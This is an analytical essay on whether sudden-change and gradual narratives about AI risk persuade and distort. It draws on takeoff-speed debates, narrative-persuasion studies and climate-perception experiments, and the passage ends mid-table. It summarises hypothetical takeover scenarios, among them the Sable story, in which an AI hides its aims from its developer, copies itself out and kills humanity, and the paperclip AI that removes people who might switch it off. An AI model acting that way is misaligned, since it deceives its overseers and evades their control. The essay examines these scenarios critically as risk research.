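# Sudden-change narratives about AI risk: why they persuade and whether they distort

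## What discontinuity narratives are and how they could distort

A discontinuity narrative is an account in which the decisive change comes suddenly and breaks with what came before. In writing about artificial intelligence (AI), the usual examples are a machine that seizes control from people and an "intelligence explosion", in which AI improves itself faster than anyone can follow. In a gradual narrative, change or harm builds up without a single decisive event. For example, jobs disappear over decades, or people hand one decision after another to machines until they can no longer take them back.

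Each kind of story frames AI by making some features stand out over others. These stories are also a form of risk communication, because people tell them to help others judge a danger and act on it. A story of sudden change may grip readers but mislead them about how fast the danger would develop or how likely it is, and one of gradual change may reassure them without good grounds.

### Six features that warnings bundle together

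A warning that AI could "suddenly wipe us out within a few years" makes several claims at once. The evidence for each is different, and a person can accept one without accepting the others.

| Feature | What it describes | A claim about this feature alone |
|---|---|---|
| Abruptness | How quickly the change happens | It would take weeks, start to finish. |
| Break from trend | Whether the change jumps well beyond what past progress predicted | Nothing in the earlier curve pointed to it. |
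| Severity | How bad the outcome is | Millions of people would die. |
| Nearness | How soon it begins | It could start before 2030. |
| Likelihood | How probable it is | The chance is one in ten. |
| Reversibility | Whether people could undo it | Nobody could restore what was lost. |

Abruptness and break from trend are the easiest to confuse. *Davidson on Takeoff Speeds*, a post on the blog Astral Codex Ten, illustrates the difference with Mount Everest. Each point on the face is at nearly the same height as the point a millimetre away, but you still would not want to ski down it. The post discusses a forecast by the researcher Tom Davidson, who expects about three years between AI that can do 20 percent of human jobs, weighted by economic value, and AI that can do all of them, with clearly superhuman AI within a year after that. Such a change could stay on trend throughout and still be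 over before a slow legislature had passed its first major law on AI.

Severity does not depend on speed either. In *Two Types of AI Existential Risk*, Kasirzadeh (2024) quotes the philosopher Toby Ord's comparison of nuclear weapons, which carry a small risk of sudden catastrophe, with climate change, which is continuous and delayed. Ord regards some level of catastrophe from climate change as assured, and the main doubt is how bad it will get.

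### One disaster told twice

An invented case shows how the same facts can be told in very different ways. Suppose a country's banks hand payment settlement over to AI systems. Over eleven years, the banks close the offices where clerks could settle accounts by hand, shops stop taking cash, and nobody investigates two small failures. Then one Tuesday the systems all fail at once. For nineteen days no wages arrive and pharmacies cannot order stock, and several hundred people die because they cannot get medicine.

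A writer can tell the same disaster as a sudden or a gradual story without inventing anything. The sudden version starts on the Tuesday, when a woman's card stops working at a pharmacy counter. The gradual version starts with the closing of the first settlement office and reaches that Tuesday in the last paragraph. The death toll is the same in both, but readers of the sudden version could easily conclude that the disaster gave no warning and that the remedy is an emergency switch. Readers of the gradual version could conclude that such dangers leave years for correction, although by that Tuesday it was too late.

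### The two storylines about AI

The sudden-change narrative dates from the early years of electronic computing. Muehlhauser (2012), in *AI Risk & Opportunity*, traces it to the mathematician Alan Turing, who wrote in 1951 that once machine thinking had started "it would not take long to outstrip our feeble powers".

In 1965, the statistician I. J. Good proposed a mechanism for sudden change in AI. He defined an ultraintelligent machine as one that far surpasses any human at every intellectual activity. Designing machines is an intellectual activity, so this machine could design better machines, and human intelligence would fall far behind. Good also thought that people would probably build one before the end of the twentieth century. He was wrong about the date, but that doesn't affect his argument about the mechanism. However, the argument's premises don't specify how long each round of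 redesign takes. They would still hold if each better machine took thirty years to develop.

*The Coming Technological Singularity* (Vinge, 1993), one of the founding texts of the sudden-change narrative, bases its forecast on a steady trend and predicts a gradual lead-up. Vernor Vinge, a mathematician and science fiction writer, used "singularity" for the point at which existing models of the world stop working. He wrote that it might come "in the blink of an eye" and expected the triggering event to surprise even the researchers who caused it. But he derived its date, between 2005 and 2030, from decades of steady improvement in computer hardware. He also listed slow signs that would come first, including the automation of higher and higher levels of work.

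Economist Robin Hanson and AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky debated the two storylines in blog posts in late 2008, later published as a book, *The Hanson-Yudkowsky AI-Foom Debate* (Hanson and Yudkowsky, 2013). ("Foom" is slang for very rapid self-improvement.) Yudkowsky argued that progress had so far come from human brains that stayed the same, but that if AI did the research and each advance made the researcher smarter, growth would outrun an ordinary exponential curve. "You can't count on warning, or time to react," he wrote. Hanson summed up Yudkowsky's fear as a single AI that grows within a few weeks from weak and unnoticed to strong enough to take over the world.

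Hanson answered with the example of Douglas Engelbart, an engineer who in 1962 proposed using computers to build tools that would help build better tools. Engelbart's team demonstrated the mouse, hypertext and video conferencing in 1968, but it lost most of its funding in the early 1970s and never gained a dominant position. Hanson thought this was because useful tools need thousands of small insights from a large community of builders and users. He doubted that there was a series of great insights in AI for one team to find. Twenty such insights, each doubling a system's power, would multiply it by about a million, and he did not think even that would be enough for one AI to conquer the world.

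The disagreement between Yudkowsky and Hanson is only partly about fast versus slow change, though readers often reduce it to that. Yudkowsky understood Hanson to be forecasting an economy that doubles every month after the next great innovation, which nobody living through it would call gradual. Hanson thought their deepest disagreement was about locality, meaning whether one project could race ahead of everyone else or many would advance together by sharing improvements.

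The philosopher Nick Bostrom sorted the possibilities by length in his book *Superintelligence* (2014). The word "takeoff" refers to the period in which AI goes from roughly human ability to far beyond it. According to *Superintelligence 6*, a reading group's summary of the relevant chapter, Bostrom counted a takeoff as slow if it lasts decades or centuries, moderate if it lasts months or years, and fast if it lasts minutes to days. He also offered a simple equation:

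rate of change in intelligence = optimization power / recalcitrance

A system's intelligence grows at a rate equal to optimization power, the effort put into improving it, divided by recalcitrance, how hard it is to improve. Suppose the AI does most of the work on itself, so that effort rises in proportion to its intelligence. If recalcitrance stays constant, intelligence grows exponentially. If recalcitrance rises in proportion to intelligence, growth is linear. If recalcitrance falls, growth is faster than exponential. Stories of sudden change and of gradual change both fit this equation, and much of the disagreement between them is about recalcitrance.

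Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher, made the best-known case for a slow takeoff in 2018. He argued that people can usually build a worse version of something before a good one, and that a worse version of human-level AI would already be very valuable, so he expected weaker systems to transform the economy before the strongest ones arrived. *Yudkowsky Contra Christiano On AI Takeoff Speeds*, also from Astral Codex Ten, reports his prediction that world output will double over some complete four-year interval before it first doubles within a single year. The post adds that Christiano still gave a fast takeoff about a one-in-three chance.

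In Christiano's "slow" takeoff, the economy doubles in four years, which means growth of about 19 percent a year. At 3 percent a year, close to the world's recent pace, doubling takes about 23 years. Bostrom timed a rise in machine ability and Christiano timed economic output, so their categories do not correspond exactly, but Bostrom would call a transition of a few years "moderate" and Christiano would call it "slow". A newspaper reader who learns that some experts expect a slow takeoff may well picture something closer to the decades in Bostrom's "slow" category.

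### Decisive and accumulative risk

How an AI disaster would unfold is a separate question from how fast AI progresses. Kasirzadeh, a philosopher at Carnegie Mellon University, set out two hypotheses about how AI could cause an existential catastrophe, in which humanity dies out or suffers a decline from which it cannot recover.

Under the decisive hypothesis, the danger comes from abrupt, large-scale events caused by a superintelligent AI. A standard example is Bostrom's thought experiment about an AI whose only goal is to make paperclips, which gets rid of humans because they might switch it off and their bodies contain usable material. Under the accumulative hypothesis, the danger comes from "a series of smaller, lower-severity disruptions over time" that weaken society "until a triggering event causes unrecoverable collapse".

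Kasirzadeh cites a 2020 passage from Ord as evidence that the decisive view is the conventional one. Ord takes catastrophe in its usual sense of a "single decisive event", rather than a combination of events that is bad in total, and says that a true existential catastrophe must be "the decisive moment of human history". Kasirzadeh takes this to suggest sudden, cataclysmic events. The passage supports the idea of a single event more than the idea of a sudden one, because an event can decide the future and still unfold over years. Ord's comparison of nuclear weapons with climate change also shows that he was considering slow catastrophes too.

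She illustrates the accumulative path with a thought experiment set in 2040. AI-made falsehoods have spoiled public debate, household devices have become entry points for attackers, surveillance has worn down trust, and automation has eliminated nearly 40 percent of the jobs that existed before 2025. None of these harms is fatal alone. Then an AI-driven cyberattack cuts the power on three continents, markets crash, and riots follow. Governments are too weak and distrusted to cooperate, so they cannot restore order, and regional conflicts grow into wars.

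So the accumulative story also ends suddenly, with a date, a trigger, and a blackout that a novelist could dramatize. It differs from the decisive story because earlier harms have already weakened society. The same attack would have caused only temporary disruption in a healthy society. Other gradual accounts, such as gradual disempowerment, in which people slowly lose influence over their institutions, need no trigger.

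Kasirzadeh's argument is conceptual. Her diagram of the two paths has no units on its time axis, she estimates no probabilities, and she leaves computer simulation to later research. She concludes that there is no inherent reason to think the accumulative hypothesis less plausible than the decisive one. Her argument is enough to justify considering the accumulative hypothesis, but it gives no reason to think it more plausible.

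### When a message distorts

A message distorts if it moves people's beliefs about a risk's speed, likelihood, severity or controllability away from what the evidence supports. Whether it distorts therefore depends on the audience as well as the text. If the evidence supported a 5 percent chance of some disaster, the same story could improve one reader's estimate by raising it from 1 percent to 4 percent and distort another's by raising it from 8 percent to 20 percent.

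The evidence about AI seldom supports one agreed figure, and where well-informed people disagree widely, nobody can call a belief within their range distorted. It is still possible to detect an error when a reader's belief falls outside that range, or when the reader becomes certain although the evidence is thin. A story may also change a belief it gives no information about. For example, readers may come to think a disaster is more likely after a story that gives information only about its speed.

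Gradual narratives can also distort. Readers may infer from "step by step" that there will be time to put things right, and this belief about controllability may be false. If it is, they would be complacent, meaning less concerned or prepared than the evidence warrants. Sudden narratives can also cause complacency if readers find them too outlandish to take seriously.

Accuracy is also separate from persuasiveness, because a simpler story can sound better without being better supported. Yudkowsky, for example, believed that there were many independent reasons to expect a sharp upward turn in AI progress. He remarked that if he had relied on just one of them, the leap from ape to human intelligence, the story would have been simpler and "closer to fitting on a T-shirt".

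A message may be accurate and persuasive but still of little use to people who have to act on it. Kasirzadeh argues that decisive risks call for central controls on advanced AI, similar to the nuclear non-proliferation regime, while accumulative risks call for many bodies to monitor separate sectors and share their findings. A minister who is rightly convinced that the danger is grave, but mistakes one type of risk for the other, could fund the wrong response.

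### Terms from the research

Much of the evidence on how people respond to such stories comes from survey experiments. Researchers randomly assign people to read different texts, then ask everyone the same questions. Because the assignment is random, any difference in the answers larger than chance would produce comes from the texts. With the payments disaster, a third of the sample might read the version that starts on the Tuesday, a third the version that starts eleven years earlier, and a third an article about gardening. The gardening readers are the control group. Without them, researchers could learn that one version worries people more than the other, but not whether either makes people more worried than they already were. One weakness of the method is that most such studies record what people report minutes after reading, which may not last or affect what they do.

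Preregistration means researchers publish their hypotheses and analysis plan before they collect the data. It guards against picking out lucky results. If a message has no effect and researchers test it on ten independent questions, each with a 5 percent chance of a false alarm, the chance of at least one false alarm is about 40 percent.

The standardised effect size, *d*, makes results on different scales comparable. It is the difference between two groups' averages divided by the standard deviation, which measures how widely individual answers spread. If readers of the sudden version average 54 on a 100-point scale of concern, the control group averages 50, and the standard deviation is 20, then *d* is 0.2. By a common rule of thumb, 0.2 is small, 0.5 medium and 0.8 large. At 0.2 the groups overlap almost entirely. If the answers follow a bell curve, about 58 percent of those who read the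 sudden version are more concerned than the average person in the control group.

A Bayes factor compares two hypotheses by how well each predicted the results. A factor of 10 in favour of an effect means that the results were ten times as probable if the message has an effect as if it has none, which would move someone from even odds to ten to one. A factor of one tenth is equally strong evidence for no effect, and a factor near 1 favours neither hypothesis much. When a study finds no difference between a sudden and a gradual message, the factor can distinguish good evidence that the two work alike from a sample too small to show anything. Its value depends partly on how large an effect the researchers assumed was possible.

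## How stories persuade and why sudden change makes a strong story

A reader of the Tuesday version of the payments disaster learns nothing general about banks or software, but may finish it more worried about automated payments. Much of the research on how this happens is about readers' absorption in a story, which psychologists call transportation and measure by questionnaire.

### Absorption and belief

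In *The Role of Transportation in the Persuasiveness of Public Narratives*, Green and Brock (2000) wrote the standard questionnaire for measuring how absorbed a reader is in a story. Readers rate 15 statements, such as "I was mentally involved in the narrative while reading it", four of which are about how vividly they pictured particular characters or objects. Green and Brock expected absorption to change beliefs because an absorbed reader has little attention left for objections, vivid images make the events feel more like lived experience, and a reader who cares about a character gives more weight to what that character goes through.

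In Green and Brock's first three experiments, students read "Murder at the Mall", a true account of a psychiatric patient who stabs a little girl to death in a shopping mall. The story contains no argument about crime or psychiatric care, but students who reported being more absorbed in it thought such stabbings were more common and were more inclined to restrict psychiatric patients' freedom. These experiments only compared students who happened to differ in absorption, so people who already feared violence may have found the story more gripping. To check, the researchers recorded the beliefs of 50 other students several weeks before they read it. Those earlier beliefs did not predict how absorbed the students became.

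The fourth experiment changed absorption directly. In its story, "Two Were Left", a boy and his dog drift on an iceberg without food. The boy considers killing the dog, but neither harms the other, and a pilot rescues them. Some students read it as they would for pleasure. Others had to circle words too hard for a ten-year-old, which kept their minds off the plot. The circling group reported less absorption (59.0 against 63.8, on a scale from 15 to 105) and agreed less with the story's implied lessons about loyalty (4.65 against 4.86, on a 7-point scale). Agreement averaged 4.50 among students who had read an unrelated story or none.

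The gap between pleasure readers and the control group was about 0.6 standard deviations, which is large for a short fable. But the researchers chose beliefs that matched the story and asked about them right after the reading. The circling task may also have made the story harder to follow. When Green and Brock adjusted for how well students recalled the plot, the difference in beliefs between the two reading groups was not statistically significant, though it was when they used another measure of comprehension.

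They also looked for signs that absorbed readers argue back less. In one experiment they asked students to circle any passage that rang false, and the more absorbed students circled fewer. This fits the theory, but noticing passages that rang false may instead have made it harder for students to become absorbed.

Telling readers that a story was fiction made little difference to how much it persuaded them. Green and Brock presented the same text as a newspaper report, a short story or a doctor's dream, and readers' beliefs shifted by about the same amount in each case. Many students forgot the label, so in the fourth experiment students had to confirm it before they began, and the result was the same. Publishers therefore can't rely on a "fiction" label to stop an AI scenario from changing readers' beliefs.

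### How large the effects are and how long they last

*The persuasive effects of narrative entertainment* (Rahmani, Montano and colleagues, 2025) combined 77 experiments on films, television and radio, with 24,380 participants. Compared with no message or an unrelated one, stories had an average persuasive effect of 0.24 standard deviations, which is small by the usual rule of thumb. The average was 0.32 in laboratory experiments but only 0.11 in field experiments, which are closer to ordinary viewing, and the field result was too uncertain to rule out no effect.

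The effects lasted more than a day. The average effect was 0.27 in experiments where people answered questions straight after the story, and 0.20 in those where they answered more than a day later. But these were mostly different experiments with different stories. When researchers followed the same people over time, the effect almost always shrank.

A campaigner choosing between a story and a fact sheet needs another comparison, between a story and a plain message with the same content. Rahmani and colleagues found only 14 such tests. Stories were more persuasive by 0.23, but the 95 percent confidence interval, the range of true effects reasonably compatible with the data, ran from −0.13 to 0.60. *Long-term Persuasive Effects in Narrative Communication Research* (Oschatz and Marker, 2020) combined 14 studies that included printed stories and found a smaller but clearer advantage of 0.14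 immediately and 0.16 at follow-ups, two months later on average. Absorption, the best-known mechanism, explained only about 0.01 of the immediate advantage in these studies.

The results on beliefs matter most for the question of distortion, and neither analysis found that stories had a reliable advantage there. Rahmani and colleagues estimated the advantage at 0.008, and Oschatz and Marker at 0.02 immediately after the message. Stories do change beliefs compared with no message, but these analyses don't show that they change beliefs more than a plain statement of the same content. Stories had a clearer advantage for attitudes and intentions, at least in Oschatz and Marker's data.

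Environmental risks may be an exception. In *Narrative Versus Statistical Evidence in Environmental Persuasion*, Choi, Chen and Guo (2025) combined studies on the subject and found that narrative evidence raised people's perception of risk. Environmental persuasion is closer to AI warnings than are cancer screening and social stigma, the topics that dominate the wider research.

Most of these experiments also don't measure how many people would choose to read or watch a story, because participants had to take whatever the researchers gave them. Rahmani and colleagues note that people tend to enjoy stories more than equivalent factual messages, and suggest that the real strength of stories may be the audience they attract. Even if a novel persuades each reader no more than a report would, it can change more minds if many more people choose to read it.

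### What a sudden change adds

Green and Brock rewrote "Murder at the Mall", a story in which a girl is stabbed, so that a clown blowing bubbles makes her giggle instead. Each of 38 students read one version, and average absorption was 73.9 for the original and 62.3 for the rewrite. The clown can appear as suddenly as the killer, so the rewrite mainly changed how severe the event was. The difference in absorption is therefore not proof that readers like a sudden shock.

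Larger studies have looked for features that successful stories share. Aristotle thought that the best plots contain *peripeteia*, a sudden reversal of circumstances. Knight, Rocklage and Bart (2024) tested a version of this idea in *Narrative reversals and story success*. Their program scored words from −4 (most negative) to +4 (most positive), with "disaster" at −3.1 and "happy" at 2.7. It averaged the scores over successive stretches of text and counted a reversal wherever the mood switched from improving to worsening, or the reverse.

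| Texts | Number | Measure of success | Most reversals compared with fewest | Texts that changed topic faster |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Films | 3,713 | IMDb rating | About 1.4 stars higher | Did better |
| TV episodes | 19,339 | IMDb rating | About 0.35 stars higher | Did better |
| Novels | 8,663 | Project Gutenberg downloads | About 110 percent more | Did worse |
| Fundraising pitches | 1,133 | Reaching the target sum | About 39 percentage points likelier | No clear difference |

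Texts with more reversals did better in all four collections, and so did texts whose reversals were larger on average. Both results held after adjusting for features such as length and genre. But the link is weak, as the number and average size of reversals together account for about 2 percent of the variation in film ratings and 0.3 percent for TV episodes. The data also don't show that reversals cause success, since better writers may use more of them and also do other things well.

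These results give little evidence that a story does better when it is built around one terrible day. The average film had about 14 reversals, including turns for the better, and Knight and colleagues found no effect of a film's single largest reversal on its rating. Films, TV episodes and novels with gloomier language did do better, so a disaster may help a story whether it comes quickly or slowly.

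The last column of the table uses a measure of pace from *How quantifying the shape of stories predicts their success* (Toubia, Berger and Eliashberg, 2021). They divided the texts of thousands of films, TV shows and academic papers into chunks, and represented each chunk as a point in a mathematical space where chunks with similar meanings lie close together. A text's speed is the average distance from one chunk to the next. They also measured how much ground a text covers and how roundabout its path is. Viewers gave faster films higher ratings, as Knight and colleagues also found.

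This kind of speed is different from abruptness. A film can jump from a wedding to a shipyard to a courtroom while its characters' lives change slowly over forty years, and a minute-by-minute account of an explosion may stay on one topic.

A story can also be popular without changing what people believe. A viewer can give *The Terminator* ten stars without expecting machines to rise up. Of the four measures in the table, reaching a fundraising target comes closest to measuring persuasion, because donors have to act. But a donor who pays for a stranger's operation may not have changed her mind about how the world works.

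### Why people remember turning points

Turning points may also make a story more persuasive because people remember them. According to event segmentation theory, the mind constantly predicts what will happen next. When a prediction fails, attention rises and the mind treats what follows as a new event. *How the brain segments experience* describes evidence that people better remember information near the boundaries between events. But *A predictive account of how novelty influences declarative memory*, a review of research on surprise and memory, reports that people also find it harder to connect things on opposite sides of a surprising change.

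If the same is true of long stories, readers of the payments disaster might remember the Tuesday clearly but forget how it was connected to the closed settlement offices. They would then be more likely to think the disaster had no warning signs. This is an extrapolation, since the experiments used simple laboratory material such as pictures paired with rewards.

Suddenness may not be necessary for the effect. *Prediction error is out of context* reports experiments in which people divided a rule-governed sequence of items into events. They divided it more strongly when a new rule lasted for several items than when it appeared only briefly. In another experiment, they divided the sequence just as strongly when a counter showed how many items remained before the change. A move from one stable situation to another can therefore mark an event even when people expect it, and a gradual story told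 in distinct stages could have the same advantage.

Boundaries between events don't always help memory. *Conceptual Closure Elicited by Event Boundary Transitions Affects Commercial Communication Effectiveness* reports that when people watched television programmes and advertisements, brain activity linked to long-term memory often dropped briefly at these boundaries.

### How detail makes a scenario feel likelier

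A detailed scenario is easier to picture than a vague one, but every detail is one more thing that has to come true. The chance that two things both happen is never higher than the chance of either one alone. In *Extensional Versus Intuitive Reasoning* (1983), the psychologists Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman found that people's estimates often break this rule, an error they called the conjunction fallacy.

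Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman asked some students how likely it was that a flood somewhere in North America would drown more than a thousand people in the coming year. They asked others about an earthquake in California that would cause a flood and drown more than a thousand people. An earthquake is only one possible cause of such a flood, so the second event can't be more likely than the first. But the typical estimate was 3.1 percent for the earthquake flood and 2.2 percent for a flood of any kind. Professional forecasters made the same mistake. One group gave a higher probability to a Soviet invasion of Poland followed by a break in US-Soviet relations than another group gave to the break alone.

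The earthquake is a sudden cause, but a slow one could have the same effect. "Engineers neglect a dam for thirty years, and it fails and drowns a thousand people" also gives a reason for the flood, so it may seem more likely than a flood with no stated cause. How the question is worded also affects how many people make the error. When Tversky and Kahneman asked how many out of 100 people fitted a description, instead of what percentage did, the share of respondents who made the error fell from 65 to 25 percent.

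The arithmetic is harsh on long scenarios. Suppose a story has five steps, and each has an 80 percent chance of happening if the earlier ones have happened. The chance of the whole story is then

0.8 × 0.8 × 0.8 × 0.8 × 0.8 ≈ 0.33

or about one in three, although every step looked likely.

The best-known recent example of such a story is in *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025), by Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, who both work at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute. The middle of the book tells a fictional story about an AI called Sable. Sable hides its aims from the company that built it, copies itself onto outside computers, and gathers money and human helpers. It then releases an engineered disease that makes people depend on AI for treatment, and uses the time and computing power this brings to become far more intelligent. In the end everyone dies. If each of those five steps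 had an 80 percent chance of happening, a figure invented for illustration, the plot would have about a one-in-three chance of reaching its ending. Its real chance would be much lower, because the story includes far more than five specific details.

Yudkowsky and Soares have a good but limited answer to this. They offer Sable as an illustration of one route among many, not as a forecast. A beginner playing a strong chess program can be sure of losing without being able to predict a single move. Similarly, Sable's exact plot could be very unlikely even if the outcome was likely. If there were twenty independent routes to disaster, each with a 5 percent chance, the chance that at least one happened would be about 64 percent.

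However, the routes are not independent, because they all require an AI that can defeat humanity and would act in a way that does so. If the chance of such an AI were 30 percent, adding routes could not raise the total above 30 percent. The book's conclusion therefore depends on its arguments about that shared premise, and the story of Sable adds no evidence for the premise. A reader who becomes more certain of extinction because Sable's scheme felt real has made the same mistake as the forecasters.

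Multiplying the probabilities of steps can also make an outcome look too unlikely, as Yudkowsky has pointed out. In 2015 the statistician Nate Silver listed six hurdles between Donald Trump and the Republican nomination, gave him a 50 percent chance at each, and arrived at about 2 percent, but Trump won the nomination. Once a candidate has cleared three hurdles, he is probably stronger than expected, and his estimated chance at the fourth should go up. Five steps at 95 percent each give 77 percent, while five at 80 percent give 33 percent, so the result depends heavily on numbers that nobody can measure well.

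The same objection applies to gradual stories. Kasirzadeh's scenario for 2040 also depends on many things going wrong together, and its slow pace does not make that combination more probable.

### The AI stories that experts hear and miss

Chubb, Reed and Cowling (2022) interviewed 25 academics, in fields from computing to literature, for *Expert views about missing AI narratives*. The interviews, held in the summer of 2020, covered which AI stories dominate public discussion and which are missing. The academics described a split between threats and miracle cures. The threats included machines that surpass and overthrow humanity (*The Terminator* was the most common example) and dangers to people's own jobs and safety. In the hopeful stories, AI solved the world's great problems, sometimes as if by magic.

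One interviewee said the vivid stories in books by Bostrom and the physicist Max Tegmark made superintelligence easy to talk about, but this did not make it the greatest risk. Others felt there were too few accounts of ordinary, incremental uses of AI. One mentioned factories, farms and postal sorting, where AI can "make life a little bit easier around the corner". The interviewees thought such stories attract less attention because they are less sensational.

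Public storytelling also includes gradual harm. The interviewees named surveillance, loss of privacy and job losses among the dominant stories, and these harms usually build up over time. Many of the stories they felt were missing were about gradual benefits.

The interviews show only what specialists believed the public was hearing, because Chubb and colleagues did not survey the public or count the stories in circulation. Several interviewees dismissed human-level AI as science fiction, and one insisted that AI could only do narrow, specific tasks. Progress since 2020 has made that view outdated, so the interviewees would now need a better argument for their judgment that stories about powerful AI distract from reality.

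### Whether gradual stories have to be dull

Several findings suggest that slow change can make a good story, though writers about AI often assume otherwise. The stories that Rahmani and colleagues studied dealt mostly with chronic problems such as prejudice, disease and domestic violence, and on average they persuaded people. The fable "Two Were Left" absorbed its readers even though its threat, hunger, grows gradually. Among the novels that Knight and colleagues analysed, those that moved more slowly from topic to topic had more downloads.

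The best pace may also change as a story goes on. Laurino Dos Santos and Berger (2022), in *The Speed of Stories*, found that audiences preferred films and TV episodes that moved slowly between topics at the start and faster towards the end. An accumulative story about AI could easily take that shape, with years of small harms followed by a rapid collapse. Again, though, the measure tracks shifts of topic, not the pace of events.

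Suspense may suit stories about gradual danger better than stories about sudden danger. In their review *Narrative Transportation*, Green and Appel (2024) describe research in which film viewers paid closer attention at more suspenseful moments. The director Alfred Hitchcock liked to explain suspense with a bomb under a table. An unexpected explosion shocks the audience for a few seconds, but if they have seen someone plant the bomb, even a dull conversation at the table can hold their attention for fifteen minutes.

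None of these studies compares a sudden and a gradual version of the same story. A fair test would keep the characters, the death toll and the number of turning points the same and change only how long the disaster takes to develop. The gradual version could have as many turning points because a slow change in society can be abrupt for the people living through it. In the payments disaster, for example, each clerk has one last day at work even though the banks take eleven years to close their settlement offices.

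## How people perceive sudden and gradual change

Even without a story, a chart can make a slow change look sudden. Liu, Snell and colleagues (2025) presented the same warming trend in two ways in *Binary climate data visuals amplify perceived impact of climate change*. People who saw the version that looked more abrupt thought climate change had done more harm.

### The lake that stopped freezing

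The study grew out of research on Lake Carnegie in Princeton, New Jersey, where residents used to skate every winter. Grace Liu, then a student, interviewed them about the ice. She told the news site Grist that the residents had noticed they could skate less often but had not necessarily connected this to climate change.

Participants in the first experiment read about a fictional town with cold winters and a tradition of skating on its lake. Liu and colleagues randomly assigned them to see one of two graphs covering 1939 to 2019. One graph showed the average temperature each winter (continuous data), and the other showed only whether the lake froze (binary data). The researchers generated both data sets to have the same correlation with time.

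People who saw the lake graph gave the impact of climate change on the town an average rating of 7.5 on a 10-point scale, compared with 6.6 for those who saw temperatures, according to SciCommBites' *Graphs that make the frog jump*, a summary of the published paper. With real records from five lakes, the averages were 7.8 and 6.7. The standardised effect size in an earlier preprint was 0.40 (interval 0.26 to 0.54). If the ratings follow a bell curve, an effect of that size means about 66 percent of the lake group rated the impact higher than the average person in the temperature group did. The preprint lists 799 participants in the main experiments and 398 in the follow-ups, while SciCommBites lists 766 and 235 for the first two experiments and 392 for a third.

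The lake group also thought that the town's temperature had risen more, although their graph contained no temperatures.

Liu and colleagues suspected that binary data creates an illusion of a sudden shift. For example, suppose a lake freezes in any winter whose average temperature is below 0°C, and winters vary around their long-run average with a standard deviation of 2°C. If the long-run average climbs steadily from −2°C to 2°C over eighty years, the chance of ice falls gradually from 84 percent to 16 percent. But a graph of the results will probably have a solid run of frozen years at one end and a run of unfrozen years at the other, and a viewer can easily see a sudden shift between them.

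In the third experiment, the researchers asked people whether they saw a changepoint, a moment when the pattern clearly shifted. Of those who saw the lake graph, 73 percent said yes, and they tended to agree on when it had happened. Of those who saw the temperatures, an ordinary graph of gradual warming, 56 percent also saw a changepoint. The binary format therefore strengthened an existing tendency to see a break in gradual change.

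People who saw a changepoint rated the impact of climate change higher, whichever graph they had. This fits the explanation, but people who already thought the impact was large may have been quicker to see a break. The two graphs also differ in more than format, because the town valued a frozen lake in a way it did not value a temperature. *Informing the Boiling Frog*, the researchers' own account of the work, acknowledges that emotional connection and reduced mental effort could have contributed.

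### A false impression of a real trend

The illusion helped people notice a real change, since the invented town had warmed and its residents had lost their skating. The data contained no sudden shift, so people who saw one were wrong about the speed of the change, but they may have come closer to the truth about its importance. Nobody can say how much closer, because there is no correct answer on a 10-point scale of impact.

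Rachit Dubey, one of the researchers, defended the method to Grist, saying "We are not hoodwinking people" because both graphs show the same trend. This is a fair defence of the lake graph, which accurately reports whether people could skate, but a weaker defence of choosing a graph because it creates the illusion of sudden change. Dubey goes further in *How clear and simple data visualizations bring the climate crisis home*, where he recommends designs that lead viewers to see warming as a sudden shift. He gives the "warming stripes" as a good example. This popular graphic shows each year as a coloured bar, from blue for cold to red for hot, usually without numbers.

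*Know Your Stripes?* (Dawson, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) tested the stripes on 315 British adults, a third of whom saw no graph. The stripes did not measurably change how dangerous people thought climate change was. With about 105 people in each group, the experiment would probably have detected an effect as large as the lake graph's, but could easily have missed an effect half that size.

The stripes did affect some people's factual beliefs. Asked how much the world had warmed since 1850, participants guessed 6.8°C on average, when the true figure is a little over 1°C. Among people who had never seen the stripes before the study, those who saw them guessed 7.5°C, compared with 5.9°C for those who did not. Seeing the stripes did not make these newcomers more worried.

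In a second experiment, Dawson and colleagues compared plain stripes with a version that had dates, temperatures and bars of different heights. The share of people who guessed about right was 26 percent with the plain stripes and 53 percent with the detailed version, and those who saw the detailed version were no less concerned about climate change. Communicators may therefore be able to correct an exaggerated belief without reducing concern, at least over the few minutes such an experiment lasts.

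People in these experiments judge the change from a picture, whereas participants in experiments such as *Tipping points ahead?* are told in words whether to expect steady or abrupt change.

### How quickly the unusual becomes normal

Outside an experiment, people compare this winter with the ones they remember, rather than seeing eighty winters at once. If their idea of a normal winter moves along with the climate, they may never notice much change. Researchers call this a shifting baseline.

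In *Rapidly declining remarkability of temperature anomalies may obscure public perception*, Moore, Obradovich and colleagues (2019) measured how fast people's baseline for normal weather shifts. They collected 2.18 billion Twitter posts from the continental United States, written between March 2014 and November 2016, and picked out those that mentioned the weather. They compared each county's weekly temperatures with its averages for the same weeks in 1981–1990. Some places and seasons had changed much more than others since then, so the researchers could test whether people still commented on unusual weather after living through several unusual years.

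People commented more on the weather when a cold week was colder than it used to be, or a hot and humid week was hotter. But if the same unusual cold returned every year, it stopped attracting extra comment after about five years. The extra comment on heat seemed to fade even faster, though those estimates were less precise. This suggests that people judge the weather against what they experienced two to eight years earlier, and give most weight to the more recent of those years.

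People could have stopped commenting because they had adapted, for instance by buying air conditioners. To check, Moore and colleagues used software to score the mood of posts that did not mention the weather. Even after five to ten years of exposure, extreme temperatures made these posts as gloomy as they had at first, so people had stopped commenting on weather that still bothered them.

A short memory makes people sensitive to the speed of a change and much less sensitive to its total size. Suppose winters warm by 0.05°C a year and people compare each one with the winter five years before. They always find a difference of 0.25°C, even after forty years, when the total has reached 2°C. If winters warmed ten times as fast, the difference would be 2.5°C and hard to miss. Moore and colleagues ran a similar calculation with high-emissions climate projections and found that 26 percent of years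 in this century would seem cooler than expected when measured against the moving baseline.

The number of posts is an indirect measure of what people think. Someone can stop mentioning the heat and still believe firmly in climate change because they have read about it. Moore and colleagues also studied only average temperatures, and suggest that people may not get used to storms, floods and wildfires in the same way.

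People who notice an extreme event do not necessarily connect it with the long-term trend. *Record-breaking heat days disproportionately influence heat perceptions* used 1,605 survey responses about the weather in 2022. People in places with more record-breaking days were more likely to think that daytime heat had been worse than in earlier years, but were not significantly more likely to believe in climate change.

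### Why steady growth can come as a surprise

People also misjudge where a trend is going. Suppose a quantity starts at 1 and doubles every four months. It reaches 2 after four months, 4 after eight and 8 after a year, a rise of 7. Someone who expects it to rise by 7 again in the second year will predict 15, but it will double three more times and reach 64.

| Months from the start | Doubling every four months | Straight line through the first year |
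|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 1 |
| 12 | 8 | 8 |
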